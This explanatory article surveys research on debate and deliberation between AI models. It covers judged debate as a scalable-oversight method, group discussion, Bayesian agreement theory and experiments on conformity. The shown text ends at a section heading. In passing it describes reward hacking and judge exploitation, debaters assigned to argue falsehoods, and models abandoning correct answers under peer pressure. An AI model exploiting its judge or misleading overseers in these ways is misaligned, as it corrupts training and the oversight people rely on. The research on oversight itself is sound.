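# Debate and deliberation between AI systems as a way to settle disagreements

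## How AI systems are made to argue, and what is measured

In AI debate methods, two or more language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) exchange arguments about a question before anyone settles on an answer. Deliberation is the broader term for any exchange of arguments between AI systems that aims to improve an answer, whether the models argue against each other before a judge or work toward agreement. Some researchers study deliberation to get better answers from the models, and others to find a way for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task.

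An arithmetic puzzle illustrates the main options. The player must make 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using ordinary arithmetic and each number exactly once. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models which of 4, 6, 10, 3/7 and 14 appears as an intermediate result. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 6. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o's working was 3 × 7 = 21 and 21 + 3 = 24, which leaves one 7 unused and doesn't include a 6.

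The quickest way to settle this is a vote with no talk. Two models make a tie, so bring in a third, say GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and weaker OpenAI model. On its own it also answered 6, and the wrong answer wins 2–1. (Jiang and colleagues held no such vote, but the three answers come from their records.)

In another version, GPT-4o-mini acted as judge while the two larger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, each defended their own answer for five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out its equation and repeatedly objected that GPT-4o had not produced one that used all four numbers. GPT-4o replied that fractions complicate matters. GPT-4o-mini, which had got the puzzle wrong when working alone, then chose 3/7.

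The last option is to let the two larger models talk until they agree. In each round, each model reads the other's answer and reasons, then keeps its own answer or switches. In the first round they swapped answers, with GPT-4o moving to 3/7 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 6. In the second they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o moved to 3/7 again, Claude Sonnet 4 kept that answer, and GPT-4o-mini approved it. A single puzzle is not enough to rank the methods.

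Disagreements like this one are useful in themselves because they show people where to look. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a testbed for running many models on the same application, notes that disagreement between models is strong evidence that something should be checked. Their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since they share training data and defaults. In that project, a faulty translation had already passed as correct when the team tried a second model for cost reasons and got a different result.

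### Arrangements and roles

In a judged debate, two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. The idea goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed a human judge. Debaters may defend their own answers, but in many experiments the researchers assign the sides, so one debater has to argue for something false. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tests open debate, in which one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it.

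Some judged debates consider only one answer. One model gives the answer, and a debater called the critic assesses or attacks it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have a proposer write a solution and a critic state whether it agrees, and why. The judge then rules on whether the solution is correct. This critic is free to agree with the proposer, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reward theirs when the judge rejects the solution.

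A group discussion has no judge. Several models answer on their own, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again, often for two or three rounds. For example, *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tells each model to evaluate its teammates' reasoning, warns that "they may be wrong", and ends the instruction with "Update or keep your answer." After the last round, a majority vote picks the most common answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) defines the method this way for identical copies of one model, whose answers differ only because text generation is random.

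Other designs have more structure. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) have models work through a logic puzzle one character at a time. The models argue over whether the character tells the truth, lies or may do either, and each revises its own verdict before they move on to the next character. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) uses a format closer to a chat room, in which three models exchange messages of about seven words. The discussion ends when all three name the same value, or after ten rounds.

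Researchers use the word "debate" for both judged debate and group discussion. Wu and colleagues treat systems with a judge and systems that run on consensus as versions of "multi-agent debate", while Elasky and colleagues distinguish them. Group discussion is meant to produce a better answer, and every model in it is assumed to be working toward one. Judged debate is meant to produce a better-informed judge, even when one of the debaters is arguing for a falsehood. Because the aims differ, a good result for one method does not guarantee a good result for the other.

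To find out whether a debate helped the judge, researchers usually compare it with direct answering or consultancy. In direct answering, the simplest comparison, the judge gets the question and no help from the stronger models. In consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, one model alone argues for an answer, and in some versions the judge can question it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that this is also the everyday situation, in which a person has one model, one answer and one argument for it. If a judge does better after a debate than by direct answering, the stronger models helped, and if the judge also does better than under consultancy, so did having an opposing debater.

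In consultancy, researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would choose itself, so a judge who always believes it does as well as the consultant. That is a much stronger baseline when the consultant is good.

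### Why a verdict matters

Models now produce work that the people who asked for it can't check. Jiang and colleagues give mathematical proofs, software engineering and medical diagnosis as examples. Asking the model to explain its answer is of limited help. Zhang and colleagues note that the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer, and that explanations tuned for plausibility may mislead. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems more able than their supervisors, and debate is one candidate.

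The problem is most serious in training. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers refine it with feedback. The model writes answers, and a judge gives each one a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when people give the scores, and scores from another model are called AI feedback. Because human time is expensive, developers may train a separate model to predict the scores people would give, as Irving and colleagues had already planned to do.

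The judge reads the debate before scoring a solution. In the set-up of Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a judge model votes eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward is the share of favorable votes. If six of the eight votes are favorable, the solver receives 0.75 and its critic receives 0.25.

Training reinforces whatever the judge approves, whether or not it is correct. If the judge regularly approves a certain kind of wrong answer, the model will drift toward that kind. Researchers call this reward hacking. A more specific term, judge exploitation, applies when a model wins approval through the judge's weaknesses instead of through a correct answer.

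### Three kinds of question

Some tasks, such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and writing programs that must pass tests, have answers that someone can check. Wu and colleagues chose their puzzles partly because each one, unlike the task of summarizing a text, has an unambiguous solution.

The answer key can be wrong even here. Elasky and colleagues had AI reviewers check BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and the reviewers flagged at least one problem in 646 of them. One task called for a series of dates with both ends included, yet its test checked for nine entries for the range January 1 to January 10. A critic who objects that a correct program, which returns ten entries, will fail the test is telling the truth but misleading the judge about whether the program is right. A correct final answer can also rest on a faulty argument, and a test that grades only the answer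 will miss the fault.

A great advantage of forecasting questions is that their answers don't exist yet, so no model can have seen them in its training data. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, for example, asked models who would win each of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup, always before the round began. The drawbacks are that researchers have to wait for the results and need many forecasts, because one match is little evidence of whether a 70 percent forecast was sensible.

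Questions of opinion and value have no agreed answer. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same three-round discussion for questions with an answer key and for survey questions about opinions. It reports how often the majority is right on the first kind, but on the second it can report only the consensus rate, the share of initially disputed questions that end in unanimity. A high rate could mean either that the models found common ground or that they gave in to one another. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute criticized early tests of debate for using questions with clear right or wrong answers, when many real questions are less clear-cut.

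Some questions don't clearly have a correct answer, such as whether a conference should accept a given paper. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues treat the human reviewers' decision as correct, which gives them something to score against, but reviewers can be wrong.

### A weak model in place of a person

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as summarizing very long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing trade-offs between values. Nobody has an answer key for those tasks, so researchers mostly test these methods on questions that do have one. They hide the key from everyone in the exchange and use it afterward to count mistakes. In this training experiment, too, the mathematics problems came with reference answers, which the team used only for measurement and not in the debate training. If developers had such answers in the real case,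 they would train on them directly and wouldn't need the judge.

The judge is also usually a substitute, a language model in place of a person. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use models as "stand-ins for human judges" because they are cheaper and faster. Their study took about five million calls to models, far more than any panel of people could handle. The judging model is typically weaker than the debaters, because researchers want to study how a person would judge a system that outperforms them. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the models that argue and the one that judges or listens.

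Researchers can also handicap the judge by letting only the debaters read a text, such as a story. This is easy to control, but lacking information is different from lacking skill. A judge who hasn't read the story can catch up if a debater quotes the right passage, while a judge who can't follow the algebra gains little from seeing more of it. Geoffrey Irving, first author on the 2018 proposal, told Quanta Magazine that the question is in what way the debaters know more.

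All this assumes that a small model judging a large one is roughly like a person judging a future system, and that the small model makes the kinds of mistakes a person would. Developers may well use last year's model to supervise the training of this year's. In that case the assumption isn't needed, because the weak model is the real judge and not a stand-in for a person.

The analogy is weaker for human judges. Zhang and colleagues note that model judges favor answers based on their position, their length and whether the judge wrote them; people have limited attention and get tired. A small model also shares much of its training with larger ones, so it may share some of their mistakes, while a person's blind spots are probably different. People also bring their own opinions, and even in the study by Michael and colleagues, which used human judges, the judges began each debate without a strong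 one.

The bias may also work against debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that their judge models had plenty of practice at answering questions but little at weighing debates, and they call for studies with people. Zhang and colleagues say that their model-only simulations do not estimate human reliability. The same caution seems right for most of this literature, because experiments with model judges are evidence about people only by analogy.

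### What gets counted

The basic measure for judged debate is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge's final answer is correct. This figure is hard to interpret without baselines. Random guessing between two options gives 50 percent accuracy, and the main comparison is with the judge's accuracy under direct answering, which debate should improve on.

Accuracy can mislead when the judge rules on a single proposed solution. If 75 percent of the solutions are right, a judge who approves everything scores 75 percent but is useless. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and average the two scores. They also point out that approving a wrong solution is worse than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

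For group discussion the basic measure is the flip, a change of answer during the exchange. Jiang and colleagues sort what a model can do in each round into four cases. A right answer can stay right (persistence) or turn wrong (overthinking), and a wrong one can turn right (recovery) or stay wrong (stubbornness). When every answer is either right or wrong, the bookkeeping is simple:

right answers after = right answers before + flips to right − flips to wrong

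The puzzle shows why we need to count changes both to and from the right answer. One of the two models was right before the discussion and both were right afterward, a gain of one. But the models changed their answers five times along the way, three times to the right answer and twice away from it. If the discussion had stopped after the first or second round, the gain would have been zero.

Whether discussion improves accuracy also depends on how many answers were right at the start. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a discussion that corrects half of the wrong ones and spoils only a tenth of the right ones still lowers the total to 86, because it gains 5 right answers and loses 9.

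Counting how often models change their answers doesn't show why they change them. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave up the correct answer, 3/7, in the first round, it explained that its own approach had been "overly complex", though the rival solution broke the rules of the puzzle. A model may also conform, switching just because others disagree, whatever their reasons. To separate conformity from persuasion, Wu and colleagues had another model grade the soundness of each argument, then checked whether the changes of answer followed the sound ones.

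## When a stronger reasoner should yield to a weaker one

To tell persuasion from conformity, we need some idea of when a model should change its answer. Probability theory gives us one. In the simplest case, two models answer yes or no without giving arguments.

Suppose the stronger model is right 80 percent of the time and the weaker one 60 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so neither is more or less likely to be wrong when the other is. Out of 100 questions, only the stronger model is right on 32 (0.8 × 0.4) and only the weaker one on 12 (0.2 × 0.6). When they disagree, the stronger model is right in 32 of 44 cases, or about 73 percent. It should keep its answer with a little less confidence, and the weaker model should switch.

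This conclusion doesn't depend on the two models making their mistakes independently. The stronger model is right on 20 more questions in every 100, and that lead comes entirely from questions that only one of them gets right. If the models shared more of their mistakes and disagreed on only 30 questions, the stronger would be right in 25 of those disputes, or 83 percent, and the weaker in 5.

Enough independent weaker models can outweigh a stronger one. Suppose the odds that the stronger model is right start at 4 to 1, and each weaker model is right 60 percent of the time. Each weaker model that independently disagrees divides the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). Three dissenters lower them to about 1.2 to 1, or 54 percent. A fourth lowers them to 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent, so the stronger model should yield even though it is more accurate than any of the weaker ones.

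All of this depends on the dissenters being independent of one another. Suppose instead that on a random half of the questions, the weaker models all give the same shared answer, which is right 60 percent of the time. The table shows the chance that the stronger model is right when all the weaker models disagree with it.

| Weaker models against it | Independent errors | Shared answer on half the questions | Always the same answer |
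|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 3 | 54% | 69% | 73% |
| 4 | 44% | 70% | 73% |
| 10 | 6% | 73% | 73% |

With partial sharing, ten dissenters carry less weight than four, because ten independent models of this quality would almost never all agree. Their agreement suggests that they are repeating one another.

The 80 percent is also an average over many questions. On a particular question, the stronger model may be only 55 percent sure of its answer while the weaker is 75 percent sure of a different one. If both figures are trustworthy, the stronger model has a 29 percent chance of being right and should yield, even to a single opponent.

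### What an argument adds to a vote

A vote shows which answer a model prefers, but an argument can also carry information that the other side lacks. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will see and is more accurate on average, but the doctor has felt how this patient reacts to touch. Similarly, a weaker language model that has opened the right file can have information that a stronger one lacks.

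An argument can also point to an error that is easier to check than to avoid. Solving the 24 puzzle requires searching through many combinations of numbers and operations, but checking (3 + 3/7) × 7 takes one line. GPT-4o-mini failed at the search but judged correctly once it was given the equation. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) cites earlier work showing that language models are often better at evaluating answers than at producing them.

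Whether the stronger model should yield depends on how reliably it can check the weaker one's objection. Suppose that, in the 80/60 pair, the weaker model names a specific mistake in the stronger one's work, and the stronger model checks the objection and finds it sound. If such checks are right 90 percent of the time, the stronger model's original answer has about a 23 percent chance (0.032/0.14) of being right, and it should switch. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, the chance is 64 percent, and it should stay. The check must be more than 73 percent reliable to justify switching, which is the same as the stronger model's chance of being right before the check.

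That calculation assumes that the check fails independently of the original mistake. A model that overlooked a rule of the puzzle while solving it may well overlook the rule again while checking, and so reject a valid objection. It may also accept a false objection if the weaker model is good at making false objections sound right.

### Aumann's theorem and its successors

Economists have studied an idealized version of the problem since the 1970s. Their agents are Bayesian, which means they start with a probability for every possible state of the world, called the prior, and update it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in, producing a posterior. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the posteriors,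 each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that the opinions are honest.

Neither person has to reveal any evidence. If Alice knows that Bob reasons as she does from the same starting point, his opinion is evidence about whatever he has seen, and she should use it like any other evidence. If they still disagreed after sharing their opinions, one of them would be ignoring evidence.

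Aumann's theorem describes the final agreement but not how agents reach it. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two such agents with finitely many possible observations will agree if they take turns stating their probabilities and revising them. The 80/60 pair agrees quickly. Suppose both models start at 50 percent and know each other's accuracy. The weaker model leans toward no and announces a 40 percent chance of yes. The stronger model leans toward yes, but the announcement lowers its confidence from 80 to 73 percent, which it gives as its reply. The weaker model can infer the stronger one's evidence from this reply, so it also moves to 73 percent, changing its answer from no to yes.

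Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also constructed cases in which two rational agents repeat the same conflicting opinions for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite exchange of opinions, however erratic, could have come from two rational agents, provided that neither claims complete certainty and is then contradicted. In one of their examples, an expert says 3/4 every time, and the other party says 1/4 twice before agreeing. The expert is right not to move, because nothing the other party knows would change the estimate. Stubbornness or repeated reversals therefore don't prove bad reasoning, and judging either side's reasoning depends on what each side knew.

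*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two agents can reach approximate agreement without an absurdly long conversation. They can come within ε of each other, except with probability δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, each as short as two bits. This bound doesn't grow with the amount the agents know, but halving ε roughly quadruples the bound.

Aaronson also shows how strange such conversations would look. In his example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice then says 90. If they were ordinary people, Alice might hope to raise Bob's estimate to 15, but if they are ideal Bayesians, her best guess of his next estimate is 90. His estimate may turn out higher or lower than hers, but she can't predict which.

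None of this makes the agreed answer correct. In an example adapted from *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021), Alice and Bob each toss a coin in private and want to know whether the results differ. Each thinks the chance is 50 percent, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although they would have been certain if they had shared their results. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had already shown that exchanging opinions can fall short of pooling the evidence, though they considered such cases rare. Frongillo and colleagues prove that agreement does imply accuracy when the agents' information is substitutable, meaning that what Alice knows is less useful to someone who already knows what Bob knows. The opposite is true when two models each hold one of two steps needed for a proof. Each step is more useful to someone who has the other,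 so the models have to exchange the steps themselves.

### Do language models meet the premises?

Aaronson blames the shared prior for the theorem's poor fit to human life. He remarks that children at Sunday school aren't updating a common prior over religions, because the lessons are partly what sets their priors. The premise is less far-fetched for language models, since two copies of one model start with the same prior and models from different developers share much of their training data. But the premise holds best for two copies of one model, and their agreement is the least useful because they have little to teach each other once both have read the same question.

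*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five model families, larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when they read new evidence. Those models were trained only to predict text, with no later training from feedback, so the finding may not apply to the assistants that take part in most debates.

A shared transcript makes every answer common knowledge, but the calculation for the 80/60 pair also needs both accuracy figures. Typical instructions for a discussion present the other answers without indicating how reliable their sources are. The assumption of honesty fails in a judged debate with assigned sides, so the theorem is at best a model of group discussion.

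The theory also assumes that the agents exchange probabilities, but models in a discussion are usually asked for an answer and their reasons, not for how sure they are. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how much can be lost in the extreme case where agents exchange only their answers. In a simplified version of their example, the chance of yes starts at 50 percent, and three successive pieces of evidence move it up or down by 20, 15 and 10 points. Alice holds the first and third pieces, Bob holds the second, and nobody can interpret a piece without knowing the effect of the one before. Suppose the true sequence is up, down, down. If they exchange probabilities, they state 70, 55 and then 45 percent, so the final answer is no. If they exchange only answers, Alice says yes, and Bob says yes because he is at 55. Alice can't tell whether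 Bob is at 55 or 85, so she can't interpret her last piece and says yes again. With only answers exchanged, the final answer differs from what the full evidence supports in a quarter of all cases.

Language models don't automatically get this benefit. Shi and colleagues had pairs of OpenAI models solve 30 small mazes, with half of the cells hidden from each partner. For three of the four models tested, exchanging stated probabilities worked no better than exchanging proposed moves. A calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it gives a move a 70 percent probability, and these models were far from calibrated. After the researchers corrected the probabilities with a small program trained on other mazes, the average success rate at least doubled. Part of that gain was easy to get because the right move was down or right 97 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule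 that replaced any preference for another direction did about as well as the trained correction.

Another result suggests that more communication is not always better. Two of the models solved almost no mazes when they passed on their full responses, including their reasoning, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 percent when it could see the whole maze.

Collina and colleagues replace the shared prior and full rationality with a much weaker assumption, which they call conversation calibration. Across all the occasions when one party says 60 percent and the other replies 75 percent, the event should happen 75 percent of the time. Ideal Bayesians meet this condition, and an ordinary prediction program can meet it with a simple correction.

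The condition is enough because a reply that is calibrated in this way has a lower average squared error than the statement it answers, and the improvement equals the average squared gap between the two. If the parties are still more than ε apart on a share δ of occasions, each round removes at least δε² of error. The error can't fall below zero, so disagreement this large can last at most 1/(δε²) rounds, which matches Aaronson's bound. If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds. The final predictions are also more accurate, on average, than either party's first ones, and longer conversations improve accuracy more.

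Under this scheme, each party adjusts its position as far as the record of similar exchanges warrants, regardless of rank. Building that record requires both parties to learn the outcome after every conversation. The scheme therefore suits medicine or forecasting, but not questions whose answers nobody can check.

### Why discussion may lead nowhere on average

Group discussions among language models usually have no such correction. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) represents each model as holding a weight for every possible answer and picking an answer at random in proportion to the weights. Each model then reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one unit of weight to an answer each time it appears.

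This resembles Pólya's urn, a classic puzzle of probability. An urn holds three white balls and two black. Someone draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of white, now 60 percent, rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so the expected share is still 60 percent. A process whose expected next value equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game, is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that a model's belief in the right answer is also a martingale, as long as that belief equals the average belief of the models it reads. Identical copies that all read one another satisfy this condition.

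Mixed groups don't, but that alone won't help them. Put one model with an 80 percent belief in the right answer among three with 60 percent, and let what each reads weigh as much as what it believed before. Everyone moves halfway to the group average of 65 percent. The strong model drops to 72.5, the weak ones rise to 62.5, and the average is still 65. Choi and colleagues show that the group's collective belief remains a martingale if all its members read one another and hold equally heavy beliefs. (What mixed groups of real models do is a matter for experiment.)

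The theorem also assumes that a right answer and a wrong answer add the same weight, and discussion can help only if this assumption fails. Its mathematical model leaves out the quality of an argument. The theorem therefore shows what follows if AI models treat one another's arguments as votes, not that discussion itself is neutral.

There is some evidence that they do. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on seven tests. A plain majority vote averaged 76.9 percent, but the average fell to 73.8 percent with two rounds of discussion before the vote and to 70.5 percent with five. A small Llama model showed the same pattern. On most tests, the average accuracy of individual copies stayed roughly level from round to round, as expected of a martingale. But the match is only approximate. On formal logic, the Qwen copies fell from 49 to 40 percent over five rounds,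 though on only 126 questions. On arithmetic, their accuracy across rounds starts at 54 percent, while copies working alone scored 81 percent, so the first exchange itself may have lowered accuracy.

These comparisons also depend on how the grader extracts the final answer from a model's text. On a set of school mathematics problems, discussion beat voting by 75 percent to 67 percent under an older extraction method, but voting led by 94 percent to 89 percent when answers had a fixed format.

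Choi and colleagues then deliberately biased the debate toward the truth by making any copy that reached the right answer keep it. Five-round accuracy on formal logic rose from 50 to 68 percent. This method requires an answer key, but the result gives an idea of how much a pull toward the truth would help.

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers models that also check the proposed answers, with the checks adding new weight to those answers. Belief in the right answer rises only if it receives a larger share of the new weight than it already holds. If a group's belief in the right answer is at 60 percent, the checks must put more than 60 percent of their weight on it. To take the lead from a minority position, the right answer needs checks that favor it by more than the margin by which it trails. In the paper's tests, copies of Qwen2.5-3B showed no upward drift, while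 the newer Qwen3-4B kept improving relative to the vote.

Other papers break the symmetry in different ways. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* proves that belief drifts toward the correct answer if models weight answers by stated confidence and confidence tracks correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) derives the same drift from training that improves each model's private assessment of what it reads. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat a vote. That proof assumes at least one response points strongly to the right idea. The two theorems are compatible because they start from different assumptions.

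### How a majority pulls the others along

Estornell and Liu also treat models as Bayesian, but in their account the influence of other answers multiplies. A model that reads a question infers an underlying idea, such as a method of solution, and answers accordingly. When it reads other responses as well, the weight of each idea becomes

weight before × P(response 1 | idea) × P(response 2 | idea) × …

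where each factor is the probability that the idea would have produced that response. Estornell and Liu call the product of these factors the skew that the other models cause.

If four responses match, and each is 1.5 times as likely under a wrong idea as under the right one, the formula multiplies the odds on the wrong idea by about five. This is correct if the responses are independent. If all four repeat one mistake from common training data, the factor should be 1.5, as in the last column of the table above, but the formula doesn't correct for this.

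As the number of identical models grows, the chance that a round of discussion changes the leading idea approaches zero. If enough responses agree, they outweigh the remaining responses and even the question. The group's expected accuracy falls as more models share a misconception, and adding models won't necessarily help, since they have probably learned the same one.

Estornell and Liu showed models 11 responses, some containing a planted answer, and found that models were more likely to repeat that answer when more of the responses contained it. Showing them only the five most varied responses weakened the effect. They also had models list and correct the misconceptions in each response. With both methods and a filter for relevance, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 93 percent on arithmetic, compared with 88 percent for ordinary discussion and 53 percent for a single copy. Estornell and Liu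 don't report the score for a plain vote among the six, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 53 to 88 percent came from discussion.

For a group that starts out divided, the additive theory of influence predicts that the average belief will stay the same, while the multiplicative theory predicts that the leading idea will tend to dominate, whether it is right or wrong. But a lone dissenter can still prevail under the multiplicative theory, because some responses can count more than others. A valid equation, for example, might be ten times as likely under the right idea as under the wrong one. It would then outweigh four opposing responses that each favor the wrong idea by a factor of 1.5, since their combined factor is about 5, but not six, whose combined factor is about 11.

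## What happens when strong and weak models discuss a question

Neither theory settles whether a strong model in a mixed group of real models would improve the others' answers or be misled by them. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from three models of very unequal strength. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B came next, and Mistral-7B was far behind. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. Each group answered 100 questions from each test, discussed them for two rounds and then voted. The researchers repeated this five times. For comparison, they also took a vote on the answers the models gave before the discussion.

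The table gives the percentage of questions that the vote got right before and after discussion.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 74.8 | 82.6 | 93.2 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
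| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

In a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistrals, discussion lowered accuracy on MMLU from 65.8 to 58.8 percent. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6 percent, so being outvoted by the weaker models had already lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Discussion did less harm when the stronger model was in the majority. Two GPT-4o-minis with one Mistral lost about 2 points on two of the tests and almost nothing on the third, which is within the statistical error.

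The group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas improved on MMLU and GSM8K, as did the group with one of each model, but these gains are measured against the group's vote, which was poor. Only one of the table's 15 results for mixed groups that include GPT-4o-mini is better than GPT-4o-mini working alone. That result is 94.6 percent on GSM8K, which is 1.4 points higher.

The vote is also an inconsistent baseline for comparing groups. On MMLU, the group with one of each model started at 57.8 percent, well below the group in which a second Mistral replaced the better Llama, probably because of how the vote handled three different answers. If so, a discussion that only eliminated three-way splits would look like an improvement in reasoning.

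These models date from 2023 and 2024, and all three are small or cheap. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) later found a similar result with models of about the same size. Groups of three different models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior) seldom did better than the best group made of copies of one model.

### The pull of numbers

Wynn and colleagues also found that, overall, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to give up a right answer when no other model in the group shared it, and the risk fell as more of the others agreed with it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't help, and in many cases it led to more changes from right to wrong.

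When strong and weak models discuss a question, a model can be swayed both by the others' arguments and by how many of them favor an answer. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, isolated the effect of numbers. They re-asked each model questions it had answered correctly, after telling it that other models had chosen a particular wrong answer. The other models were fictitious, so all 23 models in the study faced the same pressure.

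On MMLU, one wrong peer overturned 11 percent of right answers, and four overturned 23 percent. The figures were higher on GPQA, a test of hard science questions (37 and 55 percent), and on SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts (43 and 71 percent). Including one correct peer among the wrong ones lowered the SimpleQA figure from 71 to 55 percent. On MMLU, giving a one-line reason for the wrong answer made it slightly more persuasive, while expressing certainty made it less persuasive.

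Models that knew more yielded less, but how much a model yielded was unrelated to its size. On MMLU, models abandoned between 2 and 84 percent of their correct answers when four peers gave wrong ones. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports a similar spread on a different task. Qwen3.5-4B gave in to the majority 8 percent of the time, the much larger Qwen3.6-27B 39 percent, and a Llama model 90 percent. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a model will keep its answer just because it is larger.

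Models in a group may sometimes follow an answer simply because it appears in the text they are reading, rather than because another model gave it. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a single wrong answer in the prompt, with no speaker attached, changed a model's answer 91.6 percent of the time, compared with 51.3 percent when one named speaker gave it. When models switched to a wrong answer, they gave it an average probability of 0.92.

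### Leaving a wrong majority

The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which models argue about one character at a time, had much better results. Groups solved 17 percent of four-character puzzles before discussion and 69 percent afterward, and their score on eight-character puzzles rose from 3 to 36 percent. Individual members also improved, from 35 to 77 percent on the four-character puzzles, so the gain didn't come only from the final vote.

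Models that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right verdict more than 97 percent of the time. Models that began in a wrong majority usually did not reach the right verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached it in 34.4 percent of these cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0 percent, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached it in only 3.6 percent.

The 3.6 percent figure covers strong models that shared the majority's error from the start, so it does not show them giving in to the group. In a group of three, at most one other member could have corrected them, and sometimes none could. Models that were alone in being right kept their answers more readily than models that were alone in being wrong corrected theirs. Groups rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals contributed more to the final score than any other kind of change.

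Wu and colleagues graded the arguments and found that models that followed sound ones ended up right more than 90 percent of the time, while those that didn't were usually right less than 55 percent of the time. The listener's quality seems to matter here as much as the speaker's. On eight-character puzzles, teammates ended up right 93 percent of the time after a sound argument from GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weaker models, but 80 percent of the time after one from the stronger GPT-5 mini. GPT-4.1 mini had stronger listeners, because its team included Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas GPT-5 mini was talking to weaker models.

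It is less certain how much of the overall improvement came from discussion. The models had to assign every role at once in their first answers, while the discussion took them through the puzzle step by step. Working step by step may help even without discussion, but no model in the experiment went through the same steps by itself. When a group couldn't agree on a role, a supervisor model such as GPT-5 broke the tie.

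### A weaker model that helped a stronger one

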